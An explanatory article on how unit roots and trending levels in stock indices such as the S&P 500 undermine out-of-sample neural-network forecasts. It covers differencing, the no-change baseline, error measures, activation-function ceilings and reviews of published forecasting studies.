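# Why Non-Stationary Series Such as Stock Indices Undermine Out-of-Sample Forecasting by Neural Networks

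## Trends, unit roots and what a forecasting network learns

A stock index is a number that tracks the combined value of a group of shares; the S&P 500, for example, follows about 500 large American companies. Many researchers try to forecast such indices with neural networks, which are functions with many weights that a training procedure adjusts to fit examples. One difficulty is that an index drifts over the years to levels it has never held before, so a network trained on one decade may face inputs in the next that are unlike anything in its training data. Statisticians call such a series non-stationary.

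How much non-stationarity harms a forecast depends on why the series moves and on the form in which the network receives it. The baseline for measuring this harm is the forecast that the next value will equal the latest one. That baseline is hard to beat on a stock index, and a network that fails to beat it has no added value as a forecaster.

### Stationary series and two kinds of trend

A series is stationary if its mean, variance and autocovariances (the covariances between values a fixed number of periods apart) do not change over time. Its past averages are then a fair guide to its future. If a series keeps rising, however, its sample mean and variance will always underestimate those of later periods, as Duke University's *Stationarity and differencing* points out.

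The level of an index (its value) behaves very differently from its daily changes. The textbook section *Stationarity and differencing* illustrates this with 292 days of the Dow Jones index. The level wanders, while the daily changes look like white noise, a series of uncorrelated random values with constant variance. *Deep Learning Forecasting of the U.S. Aggregate Bond Index* (Verma, General and Ndzonde Fonkou, 2026) measures the same contrast in 2,000 daily observations from March 2018 to February 2026. The correlation between levels one day apart was 0.998, and between levels 21 trading days apart it was still 0.963. For approximate daily percentage changes, the one-day correlation was 0.027.

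Two mechanisms can produce a rising series, and the usual names for them go back to Nelson and Plosser (1982), in *Trends and random walks in macroeconomic time series*. A trend-stationary series is a fixed function of time plus a stationary disturbance:

$$y_t = a + bt + u_t$$

In a difference-stationary series, each value starts from the one before it:

$$y_t = b + y_{t-1} + e_t$$

Here $b$ is the average rise per period and $e_t$ is a shock, a random amount with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ that is independent of all earlier shocks. The second equation is a random walk with drift $b$, or a plain random walk if $b$ is zero.

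Both series climb by $b$ per period on average, and a chart of a few years may not tell them apart. The difference lies in what becomes of a shock. Suppose that the disturbance in the first equation follows $u_t = \phi u_{t-1} + e_t$, with $\phi$ between 0 and 1. Substituting for $u_{t-1}$, then for $u_{t-2}$, and so on back, gives

$$y_t = a + bt + e_t + \phi e_{t-1} + \phi^2 e_{t-2} + \dots$$

With $\phi = 0.9$, about 35% of a shock remains after ten days and half a percent after fifty. The series returns to its line. The same substitution in the second equation, carried back to the starting value $y_0$, gives

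$$y_t = y_0 + bt + e_1 + e_2 + \dots + e_t$$

The effect of a shock never fades, so a crash on day 10 lowers the expected level on day 1,000 by the full size of the crash. This property is called a unit root because it corresponds to $\phi = 1$, and the Augmented Dickey-Fuller (ADF) test is the usual way to check for it.

The shocks of a random walk are independent, so their variances add. After $t$ periods the variance around the expected path is $t\sigma^2$, and the standard deviation is $\sigma\sqrt{t}$. Nau (2014), in *Notes on the random walk model*, calls this the "square root of time" rule, so a forecast four steps ahead is twice as uncertain as a forecast one step ahead. By contrast, the variance of a trend-stationary series around its trend line stays constant over time.

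Suppose the logarithm of an index is a random walk with a drift of 0.03% a day and a daily standard deviation of 1%. These values are realistic, because Nau's monthly S&P 500 data from January 1950 to July 2009 have an average log change of 0.57% and a standard deviation of 4.2%, or roughly 0.03% and 0.9% per trading day. Over 1,000 trading days, about four years, the expected rise in the log level is 1,000 × 0.0003 = 0.30, with a standard deviation of 0.01 × √1,000, or about 0.32. A rise of 0.30 in the log is a 35% rise in the index, and the range within one standard deviation of it runs from 2% below the starting level to 85% above.

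A test period a few years after the training data can therefore lie largely outside the range of that data, though it does not have to. With normally distributed shocks, the index has about a one-in-six chance of ending those four years below where it began. The forecaster does not know in advance which will happen.

### Differencing, detrending and log returns

Differencing replaces each value with its change from the previous value, $\Delta y_t = y_t - y_{t-1}$. For the random walk with drift, this leaves $b + e_t$, which has a constant mean and variance, hence the name "difference-stationary". For the trend-stationary series, it leaves $b + u_t - u_{t-1}$, which is also stationary but noisier than necessary. If $u_t$ is white noise, the differenced series has twice the variance of $u_t$, and neighbouring changes have a correlation of −0.5 because each disturbance enters one change with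 a plus sign and the next with a minus sign. Statisticians call this over-differencing. Verma and colleagues looked for such negative autocorrelation in their bond data and found none, as expected if the level has a unit root.

Detrending subtracts a fitted function of time, usually a straight line. It suits the trend-stationary series, where it leaves $u_t$. In a random walk, it removes only the part of the movement that happens to look like a line, and shocks keep accumulating after the fitted period ends. Phillips and Durlauf (1988), in *Trends versus Random Walks in Time Series Analysis*, derived the large-sample effects of this spurious detrending on least-squares estimates and tests. As Nau explains, a fitted trend line passes through the middle of the data and hardly moves when a new observation arrives, whereas a random-walk forecast starts from the latest value. After a permanent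 fall of 20%, a model that assumes a return to the line will therefore keep forecasting too high.

Kuznetsov and Mohri (2018) warn in *Theory and Algorithms for Forecasting Time Series* that differencing does not always yield a stationary series. The S&P 500, measured in points, is a good example. In Nau's chart, its monthly changes are far larger towards the end of the period, when the index was far higher. Differencing has removed the trend in the mean but not the growth in the variance.

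Taking logarithms first deals with most of that. The log return is

$$r_t = \log P_t - \log P_{t-1}$$

where $P_t$ is the level of the index. For small moves it is close to the percentage change. A 1% rise is 10 points when the index stands at 1,000 and 50 points when it stands at 5,000, but the log return is about 0.01 both times. Nau's plot of monthly log changes is fairly even across nearly sixty years, apart from calmer and rougher spells and a few months of panic such as October 1987.

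When a network forecasts changes, the forecaster has to convert them back into a forecast of the level. With plain differences, the forecaster adds the forecast change to the latest level. With log returns, the forecast is $P_t \exp(\hat r_{t+1})$, so an index at 5,000 and a forecast log return of 0.002 give about 5,010. To forecast several days ahead, the forecaster first sums the forecast changes or log returns for those days. Each forecast starts from the latest known level, so it starts in the right place however far the index has moved since training. With detrended data, the forecaster instead has to extend the old trend line to the new date and add the forecast of the remainder.

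### How a network learns from past windows

A neural forecaster is a function from a window of past values to the next value:

$$\hat y_{t+1} = g(y_t, y_{t-1}, \dots, y_{t-p+1};\ \theta)$$

The window holds $p$ values, and $\theta$ stands for the weights. Sliding the window along the series produces the training examples. With $p = 3$, the levels 100, 101, 103, 102, 104 yield two pairs, (100, 101, 103) with the answer 102 and (101, 103, 102) with the answer 104. A series of $n$ values gives $n - p$ pairs. Training then adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the average squared difference between the network's output and the right answer.

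This procedure determines the function closely where the training windows lie and constrains it only loosely elsewhere. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, give an example in which machine-learning models fitted to the raw levels of a rising unit-root series could hardly forecast beyond the range of their training data. When a stock index is converted to log returns, the values in its windows are similar in size in every decade.

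Distribution shift, a mismatch between training data and later data, can take two forms, and real indices may well show both. In the first, the relation between window and future changes, so the same window now leads to different outcomes. *Dynamic TMoE* (2026), which proposes a network for drifting series, defines the problem this way. In the second, the relation stays the same and only the windows move, as in a random walk with drift. The rule "latest value plus $b$, give or take a shock" holds on day 10,000 just as it did on day 10. A network that had learned the rule for all levels would keep working, but one that learned it between 1,000 and 2,000 points may not work at 3,000. Choi, Shook and Dubrawski (2026), in *Non-Stationarity in the Embedding Space of Time Series Foundation Models*, object that much recent work treats non-stationarity as another word for shifts in mean, variance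 or trend, and so overlooks the persistence of shocks that defines a unit root.

Learning theory explains more exactly why a low training error is weak evidence of accurate forecasts here. Kuznetsov and Mohri prove that, with high probability, the expected loss on the next value is at most the sum of three terms. The first is the training loss. The second depends on how rich the set of candidate functions is and shrinks as usable data accumulate. The third, which they call the discrepancy, is the largest gap, over all the functions the learner might choose, between the expected loss on the next value and the average expected loss over the training dates. The discrepancy is zero when the data are independent draws from one distribution. When it is large, the guarantee is weak however well the network fits its training data, and more old data may not help.

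The discrepancy depends on the candidate functions as well as on the series. In one of their examples, a process steps up or down by one, with fixed probabilities, on a ring of numbers. The learner may choose any forecast of the form $c(x-1) + d(x+1)$, where $x$ is the latest value. The discrepancy is zero if $c + d$ must equal 1, but may not be zero without that constraint. The constrained forecast equals $x + (d - c)$, the latest value plus a constant, so its errors do not depend on the current value of the process. Differencing puts a similar restriction on a network, because the network's output is added to the latest level.

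Errors on fitted data are a poor guide to forecasting accuracy, so researchers measure out-of-sample error, the error on a period later than all the data used to fit or choose the model. They split the series chronologically, using the oldest part to train the weights, the next part (the validation data) to choose settings such as the window length, and the newest part for the final test. *FinTSB* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for stock forecasting, uses a ratio of 7:1:2, which would divide 2,000 trading days into 1,400, 200 and 400.

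Chronological order matters in the split because shuffling the days first, a common habit in other kinds of machine learning, would scatter test days among training days and remove the drift to new levels from the test. A less visible mistake is to rescale the whole series by its overall mean and spread before splitting it, which lets information about later levels leak into training. Hewamalage and colleagues warn against this, and also against relying on a single forecast date, since the result may reflect one phase of the market. Their usual remedy is a rolling origin, in which the forecast date moves forward through the test data, with or without refitting the model at each step.

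Choosing how much history to train on is harder. Hu and colleagues argue that three to five years of stock data contain too few kinds of market movement, and that datasets covering more than a decade have severe distribution shift.

### The no-change forecast and the error measures

The no-change forecast, also called the naive, persistence or random-walk forecast, is $\hat y_{t+h} = y_t$ for every horizon $h$. For a random walk without drift, no forecast based on the past has a smaller expected squared error. A forecast $f$ of the next value has an expected squared error of $\sigma^2 + (f - y_t)^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the steps. This is smallest when $f = y_t$, so a network that does better than the no-change forecast on such a series does so by luck.

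A stock index has some drift, so in principle a forecast that includes it can beat a forecast of no change. In the example above the improvement is tiny, because ignoring a drift of 0.03% a day only raises the typical one-day error from 1% to √(1² + 0.03²)%, or 1.00045%. The forecaster also has to estimate the drift, and after 1,000 trading days, or about four years, the standard error of that estimate is 0.032%, slightly more than the drift itself. With that much data, forecasts that use the estimated drift are no more accurate, on average, than forecasts that assume none. Drift does matter over horizons of years, but most experiments with networks test forecasts of the next day or the next few weeks.

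Charts make it hard to see when a network has only learned the no-change forecast. Plotted against the index, that forecast is the same curve shifted one day to the right, so it looks like an excellent fit. Hewamalage and colleagues explain that people notice the small horizontal gap between the curves, but the error is the vertical gap. When they differenced a simulated unit-root series before training, their models' forecasts looked much like the no-change forecast and added nothing to it.

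The comparison therefore has to rest on numbers. Writing $e_t = y_t - \hat y_t$ for the error on each of $n$ test days, the two commonest measures are the root mean squared error and the mean absolute error:

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} e_t^2} \qquad\qquad \text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} |e_t|$$

MAE and RMSE are both in the units of the series. RMSE gives more weight to large misses, so errors of 1, 1, 1 and 5 have an MAE of 2 but an RMSE of about 2.65. On an index, neither means much alone. *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (2026), a study of S&P 500 forecasting, points out that an RMSE in index points is uninformative about what a network has learned unless it is compared with the no-change forecast's RMSE. For an index near 5,000 with a daily standard deviation of 1%, the no-change forecast would have an RMSE of about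 50 points, so a network with an RMSE of 60 points does worse, even though its error is only 1.2% of the index level.

Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed a measure with the comparison built in. The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) divides the forecast's MAE by the MAE of the one-step no-change forecast over the $T$ values of the training data:

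$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\text{MAE}}{q}, \qquad q = \frac{|y_2 - y_1| + |y_3 - y_2| + \dots + |y_T - y_{T-1}|}{T-1}$$

A MASE of 2 means that the errors are on average twice those of the no-change forecast in the training period. For index levels, a value below 1 does not always mean that a network beat the no-change forecast in the test period, because the denominator comes from earlier years. Suppose that the index averages 1,000 in training and 2,000 in the test period, and that the average daily move is 0.8% throughout. The denominator is then 8 points, while the no-change forecast misses by an average of 16 points in the test period. Its own MASE is 2, so a network that scores 1.9 has beaten it. In an unusually calm test period, a network that scores 0.9 may have done worse than the no-change forecast.

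The forecast horizon can mislead in a similar way. On a random walk, the no-change forecast for 20 days ahead has errors about √20, or 4.5, times as large as those for one day ahead, so its MASE will be around 4.5 even if the market has not changed. It is safer to compute the same measure for the network's forecast and the no-change forecast, at the same horizon and on the same test days.

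## An S&P 500 network tested at levels above its training data

When an index keeps rising, a chronological split puts the highest levels into the test period. Kamalov, Smail and Gurrib (2021) used such a split in *Stock Price Forecast with Deep Learning*, where they trained eight small networks to forecast the S&P 500's next-day level from the previous 14 trading days. The inputs were index levels and perhaps trading volumes, as the paper's descriptions are inconsistent.

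The networks were fully connected, convolutional or recurrent. In a fully connected layer, every unit receives every input. A convolutional layer slides short filters along the window, so it compares neighbouring days. A recurrent network reads the days in order and carries a summary forward from each day to the next. One of the recurrent networks was an LSTM (long short-term memory), which has gates that control how much of the summary it keeps. Kamalov and colleagues trained each network with SGD, RMSprop and Adam, which are optimisers (procedures that adjust the weights), making 24 combinations of network and optimiser.

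They split about 30 years of daily values 70/15/15 into training, validation and test data. A companion paper with the same span and split, *Forecasting with Deep Learning* (Kamalov, Smail and Gurrib, 2021), uses data from 15 July 1990 to 15 July 2020. If both studies used the same data, the training period ended around July 2011 and the test period began around January 2016.

Before training, they rescaled every level $X$ by the smallest and largest levels in the training data:

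$$X' = \frac{X - \min(X_{\text{train}})}{\max(X_{\text{train}}) - \min(X_{\text{train}})}$$

Scaling the index by its training minimum and maximum avoids leaking later levels into training, but later values can then exceed 1. Between 1990 and 2011 the index ranged from roughly 300 points to 1,565, so one scaled unit was about 1,265 points. The index passed its old record in March 2013, reached 2,131 (1.45 in scaled units) during the validation period, and peaked at 3,386 (2.44) in February 2020. The whole test period lay above the original training range. Kamalov and colleagues warned that the gap between training and validation values "may lead to underperformance".

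### Low validation error, high test error

Training stopped once the validation error had not fallen for ten epochs, or passes through the data. Kamalov and colleagues then retrained each network on the training and validation data together, for the number of epochs that had worked best, and measured its MAE on the test data. These are the results for two of the optimisers, in scaled units:

| Network | Adam, validation | Adam, test | RMSprop, validation | RMSprop, test |
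|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 fully connected units | 0.0113 | 0.0198 | 0.0128 | 0.0237 |
| 14, then 7 fully connected units | 0.0126 | 0.0324 | 0.0322 | 0.0262 |
| 4 recurrent units | 0.0156 | 0.0232 | 0.0161 | 0.0202 |
| 4 recurrent, then 4 fully connected units | 0.0129 | 0.0201 | 0.0174 | 0.0270 |
| 6 recurrent units | 0.0112 | 0.0583 | 0.0150 | 0.0148 |
| 6 LSTM units | 0.0106 | 0.0666 | 0.0178 | 0.0260 |
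| 4 convolutional filters | 0.0166 | 0.0284 | 0.0291 | 0.0276 |
| 4 convolutional filters, then a fully connected layer | 0.0185 | 0.0278 | 0.0311 | 0.0418 |

The LSTM trained with Adam had the lowest validation error of all 24 combinations, 0.0106, or about 13 index points. Its test error was 0.0666, about 84 points, and only one combination did worse. Anyone who had chosen a network by validation error, the usual procedure, would have chosen this one. (The caption above the Adam results credits the LSTM with the lowest test error, but the numbers and the surrounding text contradict it.)

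The best test result, 0.0148, came from six recurrent units trained with RMSprop. Seven other combinations had lower validation errors, so only the test results single this one out, and the best of 24 test results is likely to be partly luck. Kamalov and colleagues observed that its forecasts overlap "almost entirely" with the actual index on a chart, but the no-change forecast would overlap just as well.

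They attributed the high test errors under Adam to overfitting, which means fitting accidents of the training data that do not recur. Just before that, they had taken the close training and validation curves as a sign that the networks were not overfitting. Both statements could be true, because they retrained the networks between validation and testing. Retraining produced new weights, and they had no validation data left to check them.

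The higher level of the index can by itself account for part of the rise in error. The index averaged very roughly 1,700 points in the validation period and 2,600 in the test period, so a forecaster's MAE would grow by about half even if its percentage error stayed the same. Under Adam, five of the eight networks had test errors between 1.5 and 1.8 times their validation errors, which is close to that increase. The LSTM's error grew 6.3-fold and that of the six recurrent units 5.2-fold, far more than the higher index level can explain.

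The design cannot separate overfitting from distribution shift for those two networks. It also cannot rule out an unlucky set of starting weights, since the paper reports only one result per combination. The test period also included the crash of early 2020, when the index fell 34% in about a month. Repeated runs from different starting weights would have shown how much the results vary by chance. Training the same networks on log returns would have removed most of the shift in level without changing the test days.

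Kamalov and colleagues did not report the error of a no-change forecast, but it can be roughly estimated. Daily moves with a standard deviation of about 1% have an average size of 0.7% to 0.8%. At an average index level of 2,600, the no-change forecast would miss by 18 to 21 points, or 0.014 to 0.016 in scaled units. The best network's error of 0.0148 falls inside that range, so the experiment gives no evidence that any of the networks beat the no-change forecast. The LSTM's error was more than four times as large. The companion paper, which forecasts only whether the index will rise or fall, lacks a similar comparison. Its best network was right on 56.2% of days, which Kamalov and colleagues compared with 50% for random guessing, but forecasting "up" every day also beats 50% in a rising market.

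### Networks with a ceiling

A network's behaviour at new levels depends heavily on its activation function, the curve that each hidden unit applies to a weighted sum of its inputs. The tanh and sigmoid functions are both S-shaped, but tanh stays between −1 and 1 and the sigmoid between 0 and 1. ReLU, which Kamalov and colleagues used, returns zero for negative sums and leaves positive sums unchanged.

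With one hidden layer of $k$ tanh units, the forecast from an input window $x$ is

$$g(x) = \gamma_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \beta_i \tanh(\alpha_i + a_i^\top x)$$

where $\gamma_0$, $\beta_i$, $\alpha_i$ and $a_i$ are weights. No tanh term can exceed 1 in size, so the forecast can never rise above $\gamma_0 + |\beta_1| + \dots + |\beta_k|$. Once training has fixed the weights, that ceiling stays where it is however high the index climbs.

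If the output itself passes through tanh, the network cannot produce a price above the one scaled to 1. *Backtesting Trading Strategies with GAN To Avoid Overfitting* (2022) describes such a network, which generates artificial price paths. Its training data were scaled to run from −1 to 1, so the ceiling was the highest training price. The remedy was to raise the ceiling by dividing the scaled values by a constant $\lambda$ of at least 1. With training levels between 300 and 1,565 points, $\lambda = 2$ would raise the ceiling to about 2,200, and reaching the 3,386 of February 2020 would take a $\lambda$ of nearly 4. A forecaster in 2011 could not have known which value to choose.

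*Common Mistakes when Applying Computational Intelligence and Machine Learning to Stock Market* (2012) recommends dividing prices by a number larger than the historical maximum to leave room for higher prices, but adds that the system is still unlikely to generalise outside the region it was trained on. In its example, the forecasts start close to the actual prices and then fall short of the later, higher ones.

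A ceiling can also come from how a network represents its output. *BinConv* (2025) presents a forecasting network that outputs a row of binary components, which together encode a value. Components that stand for values above the training range are always zero in training, and a fully connected output layer, which has separate weights for each component, can learn to leave them at zero. The paper demonstrates this on a straight upward line of 144 points, with the first 120 used for training. A version with a fully connected output layer forecast a constant equal to the training maximum. The original version, whose convolutional output layer shares its weights across components, continued the line correctly.

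### Far from the training data

Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020) proved in *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It* how networks without a built-in limit on their output behave as the input moves ever further out in a fixed direction. The output of a tanh network approaches a constant, and the output of a ReLU network approaches a straight line. This holds for any fixed number of layers and units. The constant or the slope depends on the direction and the weights.

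These results describe the limit, but an index may only have doubled. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, showed that ReLU networks get close to the limit soon after inputs leave the training range. They trained networks on various curves and fitted straight lines to the outputs outside that range. The lines explained more than 99% of the variation every time. They also proved that, for very wide networks with one hidden layer, the gap between the slope and its limiting value shrinks in inverse proportion to the distance from the origin.

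Extrapolating in a straight line could suit this task, because the no-change forecast is itself linear, with the output equal to the latest input. Xu and colleagues proved that a wide ReLU network can learn a linear rule and apply it at any distance, given enough data and training inputs that cover every direction from the origin. Windows of scaled index levels cover very few of those directions. None of their values is negative, and since neighbouring levels are almost equal, the windows lie close to the line on which all 14 values are the same. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, errors outside the training range were much larger when some inputs always had the same sign or one input never changed.

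The ReLU networks of Kamalov and colleagues therefore had no upper limit on their forecasts, but the forecasts could still have the wrong slope. Suppose a network was accurate up to 1.45, the highest level in its retraining data, and above that its forecast rose by only 0.82 for every 1.00 the index rose. The average test level was about 1.82, so the average miss from this cause would be 0.18 × 0.37, or 0.067, about the size of the LSTM's error. It is unknown whether this happened. In Keras, the software library they used, an LSTM's gates remain sigmoid functions by default even when ReLU replaces tanh elsewhere, so bounded functions may also have contributed to that network's error.

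Many recent networks use smooth relatives of ReLU, such as GELU. A GELU unit's output grows almost linearly for large positive inputs and approaches zero for large negative ones. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained networks on the curve $x^2$ between −3 and 3 and found that the outputs of 14 of 15 GELU networks kept growing beyond both ends of that range. These networks' hidden units had input weights of both signs, so some units were growing at each end. One 64-unit network returned about 1,100 at $x = 200$, where the true value is 40,000.

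Their sigmoid network levelled off at around 20 on one side and 23 on the other, although the highest value in training was 9. A bounded network may therefore keep rising some way beyond its training range before it flattens. Rocha and colleagues claim unlimited growth only for networks with unbounded outputs and no normalisation layers. They also cite experiments in which networks with many inputs drifted towards a constant instead.

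Ziyin and colleagues proposed a different activation function, Snake ($x + \sin^2 x$), and tested it on the Wilshire 5000, an index of the total US stock market. The only input was the date, so every test day lay outside the training range. After training on data from January 1995 to January 2020, the Snake network had a mean squared error of 0.0089 over the next four months, compared with 0.0113 for a ReLU network. Ziyin and colleagues also compared Snake with standard statistical models, but not with the no-change forecast.

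The Snake network also forecast a recession lasting until about early 2022, but the S&P 500 set a new record in August 2020. The four-month test period included a crash, which favoured any model that predicted a fall. Belcak and Wattenhofer (2022), in *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks*, later found that Snake networks consistently failed to continue even simple periodic signals.

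### How nearly linear the fitted function is

A tanh network can do serious damage long before it reaches its ceiling. Suppose that the training levels have a mean of 1,000 points and a standard deviation of 400, and let $x$ be the latest level in standardised units, so that $x = 2$ means 1,800 points and $x = 4$ means 2,600. The no-change forecast is simply $x$. A network might approximate it by $3\tanh(x/3)$ or by $10\tanh(x/10)$. Both are close to $x$ in the middle of the training data, but they diverge further out:

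| Latest level | No-change forecast | $3\tanh(x/3)$ | $10\tanh(x/10)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x = 2$ (1,800 points) | 2.00 | 1.75 | 1.97 |
| $x = 4$ (2,600 points) | 4.00 | 2.61 | 3.80 |

At 2,600 points, $3\tanh(x/3)$ forecasts about 2,044, an error of 556 points. The other function, whose ceiling is 5,000 points, forecasts 2,520, an error of 80 points. That is nearly four times the average daily move at that level, so the no-change forecast would still be much more accurate, even though the error looks small on a chart.

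For a function of the form $c\tanh(x/c)$, the shortfall is approximately $x^3/(3c^2)$ when $x$ is small compared with $c$. Doubling the distance from the training mean multiplies the shortfall by about eight, while doubling $c$ divides it by four. The error therefore depends on how nearly linear the fitted function is, and the training data provide little information about that. At 1,800 points, near the top of the training range, $10\tanh(x/10)$ falls short by only about 10 points. The average daily move there is about 14 points, so the curvature has little effect on the training loss.

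### A direct link from input to output

One way to keep the response straight is to add a direct linear link from the inputs to the output, called a shortcut or skip connection. With a shortcut weight of 1 on the latest value, the network becomes

$$\hat y_{t+1} = y_t + h(y_t, y_{t-1}, \dots)$$

where $h$ is the part with hidden units. If $h$ is bounded, the limit now applies to the forecast change, while the forecast itself can follow the index anywhere. In the example above, if $h$ never exceeds 0.1 in size, then at $x = 4$ the forecast must lie between 3.9 and 4.1. Setting $h$ to zero gives exactly the no-change forecast, so any improvement on it has to come from $h$.

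If training estimates the shortcut weight instead, a small error can shift the forecast by most of an average day's move. A weight of 0.99 would lower the forecast at $x = 4$ by 0.04, or 16 points, unless $h$ made up the difference.

Shortcuts matter even more when a network runs on its own output, with each forecast becoming an input for the next. In the late 1990s, Leisch, Trapletti and Hornik studied the series such a network generates when a random shock is added at every step, in *Stationarity and Stability of Autoregressive Neural Network Processes*. Without shortcuts, and with bounded hidden units, each new value is a number from a fixed range plus one shock, so the shocks cannot pile up as they do in a random walk. The paper proves that, under mild conditions on the shocks, the series settles into a stationary pattern whatever the weights.

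The function $3\tanh(x/3)$ shows how such a network loses a trend. If it starts at $x = 4$ and each forecast becomes the next input, with no shocks, the forecasts are 2.61, 2.10 and 1.82, and they keep falling towards the training mean. The network therefore forecasts as if a permanent rise in the index were temporary.

Leisch and colleagues proved that, in a network with shortcuts, the shortcut weights alone determine whether the series is stationary. If the only shortcut comes from the latest value, a weight between −1 and 1 gives a stationary series, and a weight of exactly 1 allows a random walk. Trapletti, Leisch and Hornik (1998), in *Stationary and integrated autoregressive neural network processes*, extended the theory to series that become stationary after differencing. Thielbar and Dickey (2011), in *Neural Networks for Time Series Forecasting*, derived limits for the path without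 shocks. If $\rho$ is the shortcut weight, $\alpha_0$ is a constant and the hidden units contribute between $-B$ and $B$, the path ends up between $(\alpha_0 - B)/(1-\rho)$ and $(\alpha_0 + B)/(1-\rho)$. With $\alpha_0 = 0$ and $B = 3$, the limits are ±3 without a shortcut, ±15 for $\rho = 0.8$ and ±300 for $\rho = 0.99$.

Leisch and colleagues advised differencing a non-stationary series before giving it to a network without shortcuts, because such a network can imitate the series over a limited period but will forecast poorly out of sample. They also pointed out that a network can do the differencing itself if it has a shortcut with a fixed weight of 1 on the latest value and hidden units that respond only to changes. Their paper contains proofs but no forecasting experiment, so it doesn't show how much accuracy is lost on a real index.

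The same property is an advantage for a series that does return to a stable range. Thielbar and Dickey simulated thousands of stationary series from small tanh networks with shortcut weights of at most 0.8, then fitted networks of the same form. One step ahead, the fitted networks' squared error was on average about 91% lower than the no-change forecast's, and a plain linear model's was about 81% lower. The no-change forecast is a weak benchmark when a series keeps returning to its centre. *Neural ARFIMA model for forecasting BRIC exchange rates with long memory* (Besher, Panja and colleagues, 2025) also presents the stationarity of its network model as a strength, because central banks need stable forecasts. It reports lower errors than competing models, though its one-month-ahead test covers only one month per currency. A model that must return to a fixed range has the wrong long-run behaviour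 for a stock index with a unit root.

Shortcuts have their own risk, because a weight above 1 makes forecasts explode. Thielbar and Dickey recall a 2005 comparison in which forecasts from autoregressive networks tended to explode when the networks were estimated without constraints. Combining a network with a linear model can work well if the linear part is well chosen. In *Recurrent Neural Networks with Linear Structures for Electricity Price Forecasting*, Ben Amor and Ziel (2025) used skip connections to join a linear model to recurrent networks. Their RMSE was about 11% lower than the best benchmark's on hourly prices from 2018 to 2025, a period that includes the 2022 energy crisis. But electricity prices depend on demand, fuel costs and the weather, which give a network far more to learn from than past index levels do.

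### Recurrent networks fed the latest value

How well a network forecasts beyond its training data also depends heavily on whether it receives the date or the recent values. Belcak and Wattenhofer compared the two inputs on periodic signals using a GRU, a recurrent network that is a simpler relative of the LSTM. The GRU learned the signal within the training range but failed outside it when its input was the time. It continued the signal fairly well when it received recent values and then its own forecasts, although the forecasts got worse the further they extended. Recurrent networks that used recent values failed when the immediate past did not reliably indicate the future.

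The latest level of a stock index predicts the next one very well, which helps explain why networks given the latest level often extrapolate better than networks given the date. The periodic signals, however, stayed within the same range throughout, so the GRU was tested at new times but not at new levels. On a rising index, the latest level is itself outside the training range, and it helps only if the network passes it on almost unchanged. Some recurrent networks do stay close to the no-change forecast at unseen levels, and instance normalisation, which rescales each window by its own mean and spread, keeps the inputs in a familiar range.

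The results of Kamalov and colleagues suggest that a recurrent design alone does not ensure a low test error. With SGD, the three plain recurrent networks had the three lowest test errors, between 0.0186 and 0.0214, while the fully connected and convolutional networks were all near 0.04 or above. With Adam, however, a fully connected network had the lowest test error. The network with six recurrent units had the lowest error in the study, 0.0148, when trained with RMSprop, but the same network had an error of 0.0583 when trained with Adam on the same data with the same scaling.

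## Recurrent networks against the no-change forecast on the S&P 500

Kamalov and colleagues reported one result per network and did not report the no-change forecast's error. In *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (November 2026), Sitaula and Opitz trained each of 24 recurrent networks 30 times to forecast the S&P 500's next daily close, and measured the no-change forecast's error on the same test days. On average, none of the networks beat the no-change forecast.

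### Design and results

The data ran from January 2006 to July 2025. The first 80%, about 3,840 trading days, formed the training data, and the last tenth of those days served as validation data. The test period covered the remaining 966 days, from about September 2021.

Each network received nine inputs for each of the previous five days. One was the closing level of the index. Five were economic series: the VIX (a measure of expected volatility derived from option prices), a US dollar index, the federal funds rate, the unemployment rate and a survey of consumer sentiment. The other three were indicators that traders compute from past prices. MACD compares a short-term moving average with a long-term one, ATR averages the daily price range, and RSI compares recent gains with recent losses. Sitaula and Opitz standardised the inputs using means and standard deviations from the training data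 only.

Half the networks were plain recurrent networks and half were LSTMs, and each had one to three layers. Sitaula and Opitz chose each network's optimiser, learning rate and batch size by validation error before starting the 30 runs. For comparison, they fitted five linear regressions to the latest day's inputs. The best was the Lasso, which penalises large coefficients and sets the least useful ones to zero.

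These are the errors on the test days, averaged over 30 runs for the networks:

| Forecast | RMSE (index points) | Mean absolute percentage error | Correlation with the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 53.16 | 0.817% | 0.9973 |
| Recurrent, layers of 100, 50 and 20 units | 53.97 | 0.837% | 0.9972 |
| LSTM, 30 units | 54.06 | 0.843% | 0.9972 |
| LSTM, layers of 150 and 100 units | 54.41 | 0.847% | 0.9971 |
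| Lasso | 54.63 | 0.864% | 0.9971 |
| Recurrent, 50 units | 56.27 | 0.881% | 0.9970 |

The average RMSEs of the 24 networks ranged from 53.97 to 58.79 points. For 22 of them, the standard deviation across runs was between 0.31 and 1.66 points, so their starting weights mattered little. The other two were large single-layer recurrent networks, one of which, with 150 units, had a standard deviation of 7.06 points.

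Differences of a few tenths of a point between networks deserve little weight, partly because the paper has inconsistencies. The best network's RMSE is 54.62 at one point in the text but 53.97 in the tables. Six networks also used RMSprop, an optimiser missing from the paper's list of candidates. The comparison with the no-change forecast is more robust, because all 24 averages and all five linear regressions fall on the same side of that forecast.

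### Forecasts at new levels

The highest close in the training data was probably 4,536.95 points, on 2 September 2021, which MyNorthwest's *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday* (2021) lists as a record. According to ForexLive's *Nasdaq up for the 6th time in 7 days*, that record stood until the index closed at 4,549.79 in October. The highest close in the test period was 6,389.77, on 28 July 2025, according to WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday, 7/28/2025* (2025). The test data therefore peaked 41% above the training high. The training high was about 3 standard deviations above the training mean, and the test high was about 5 above it.

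For much of the test period, however, the index was within the range of the training data. It fell to 3,577 in October 2022 and did not set another record until January 2024. From then on it stayed above 4,537, and those days make up about 40% of the test period.

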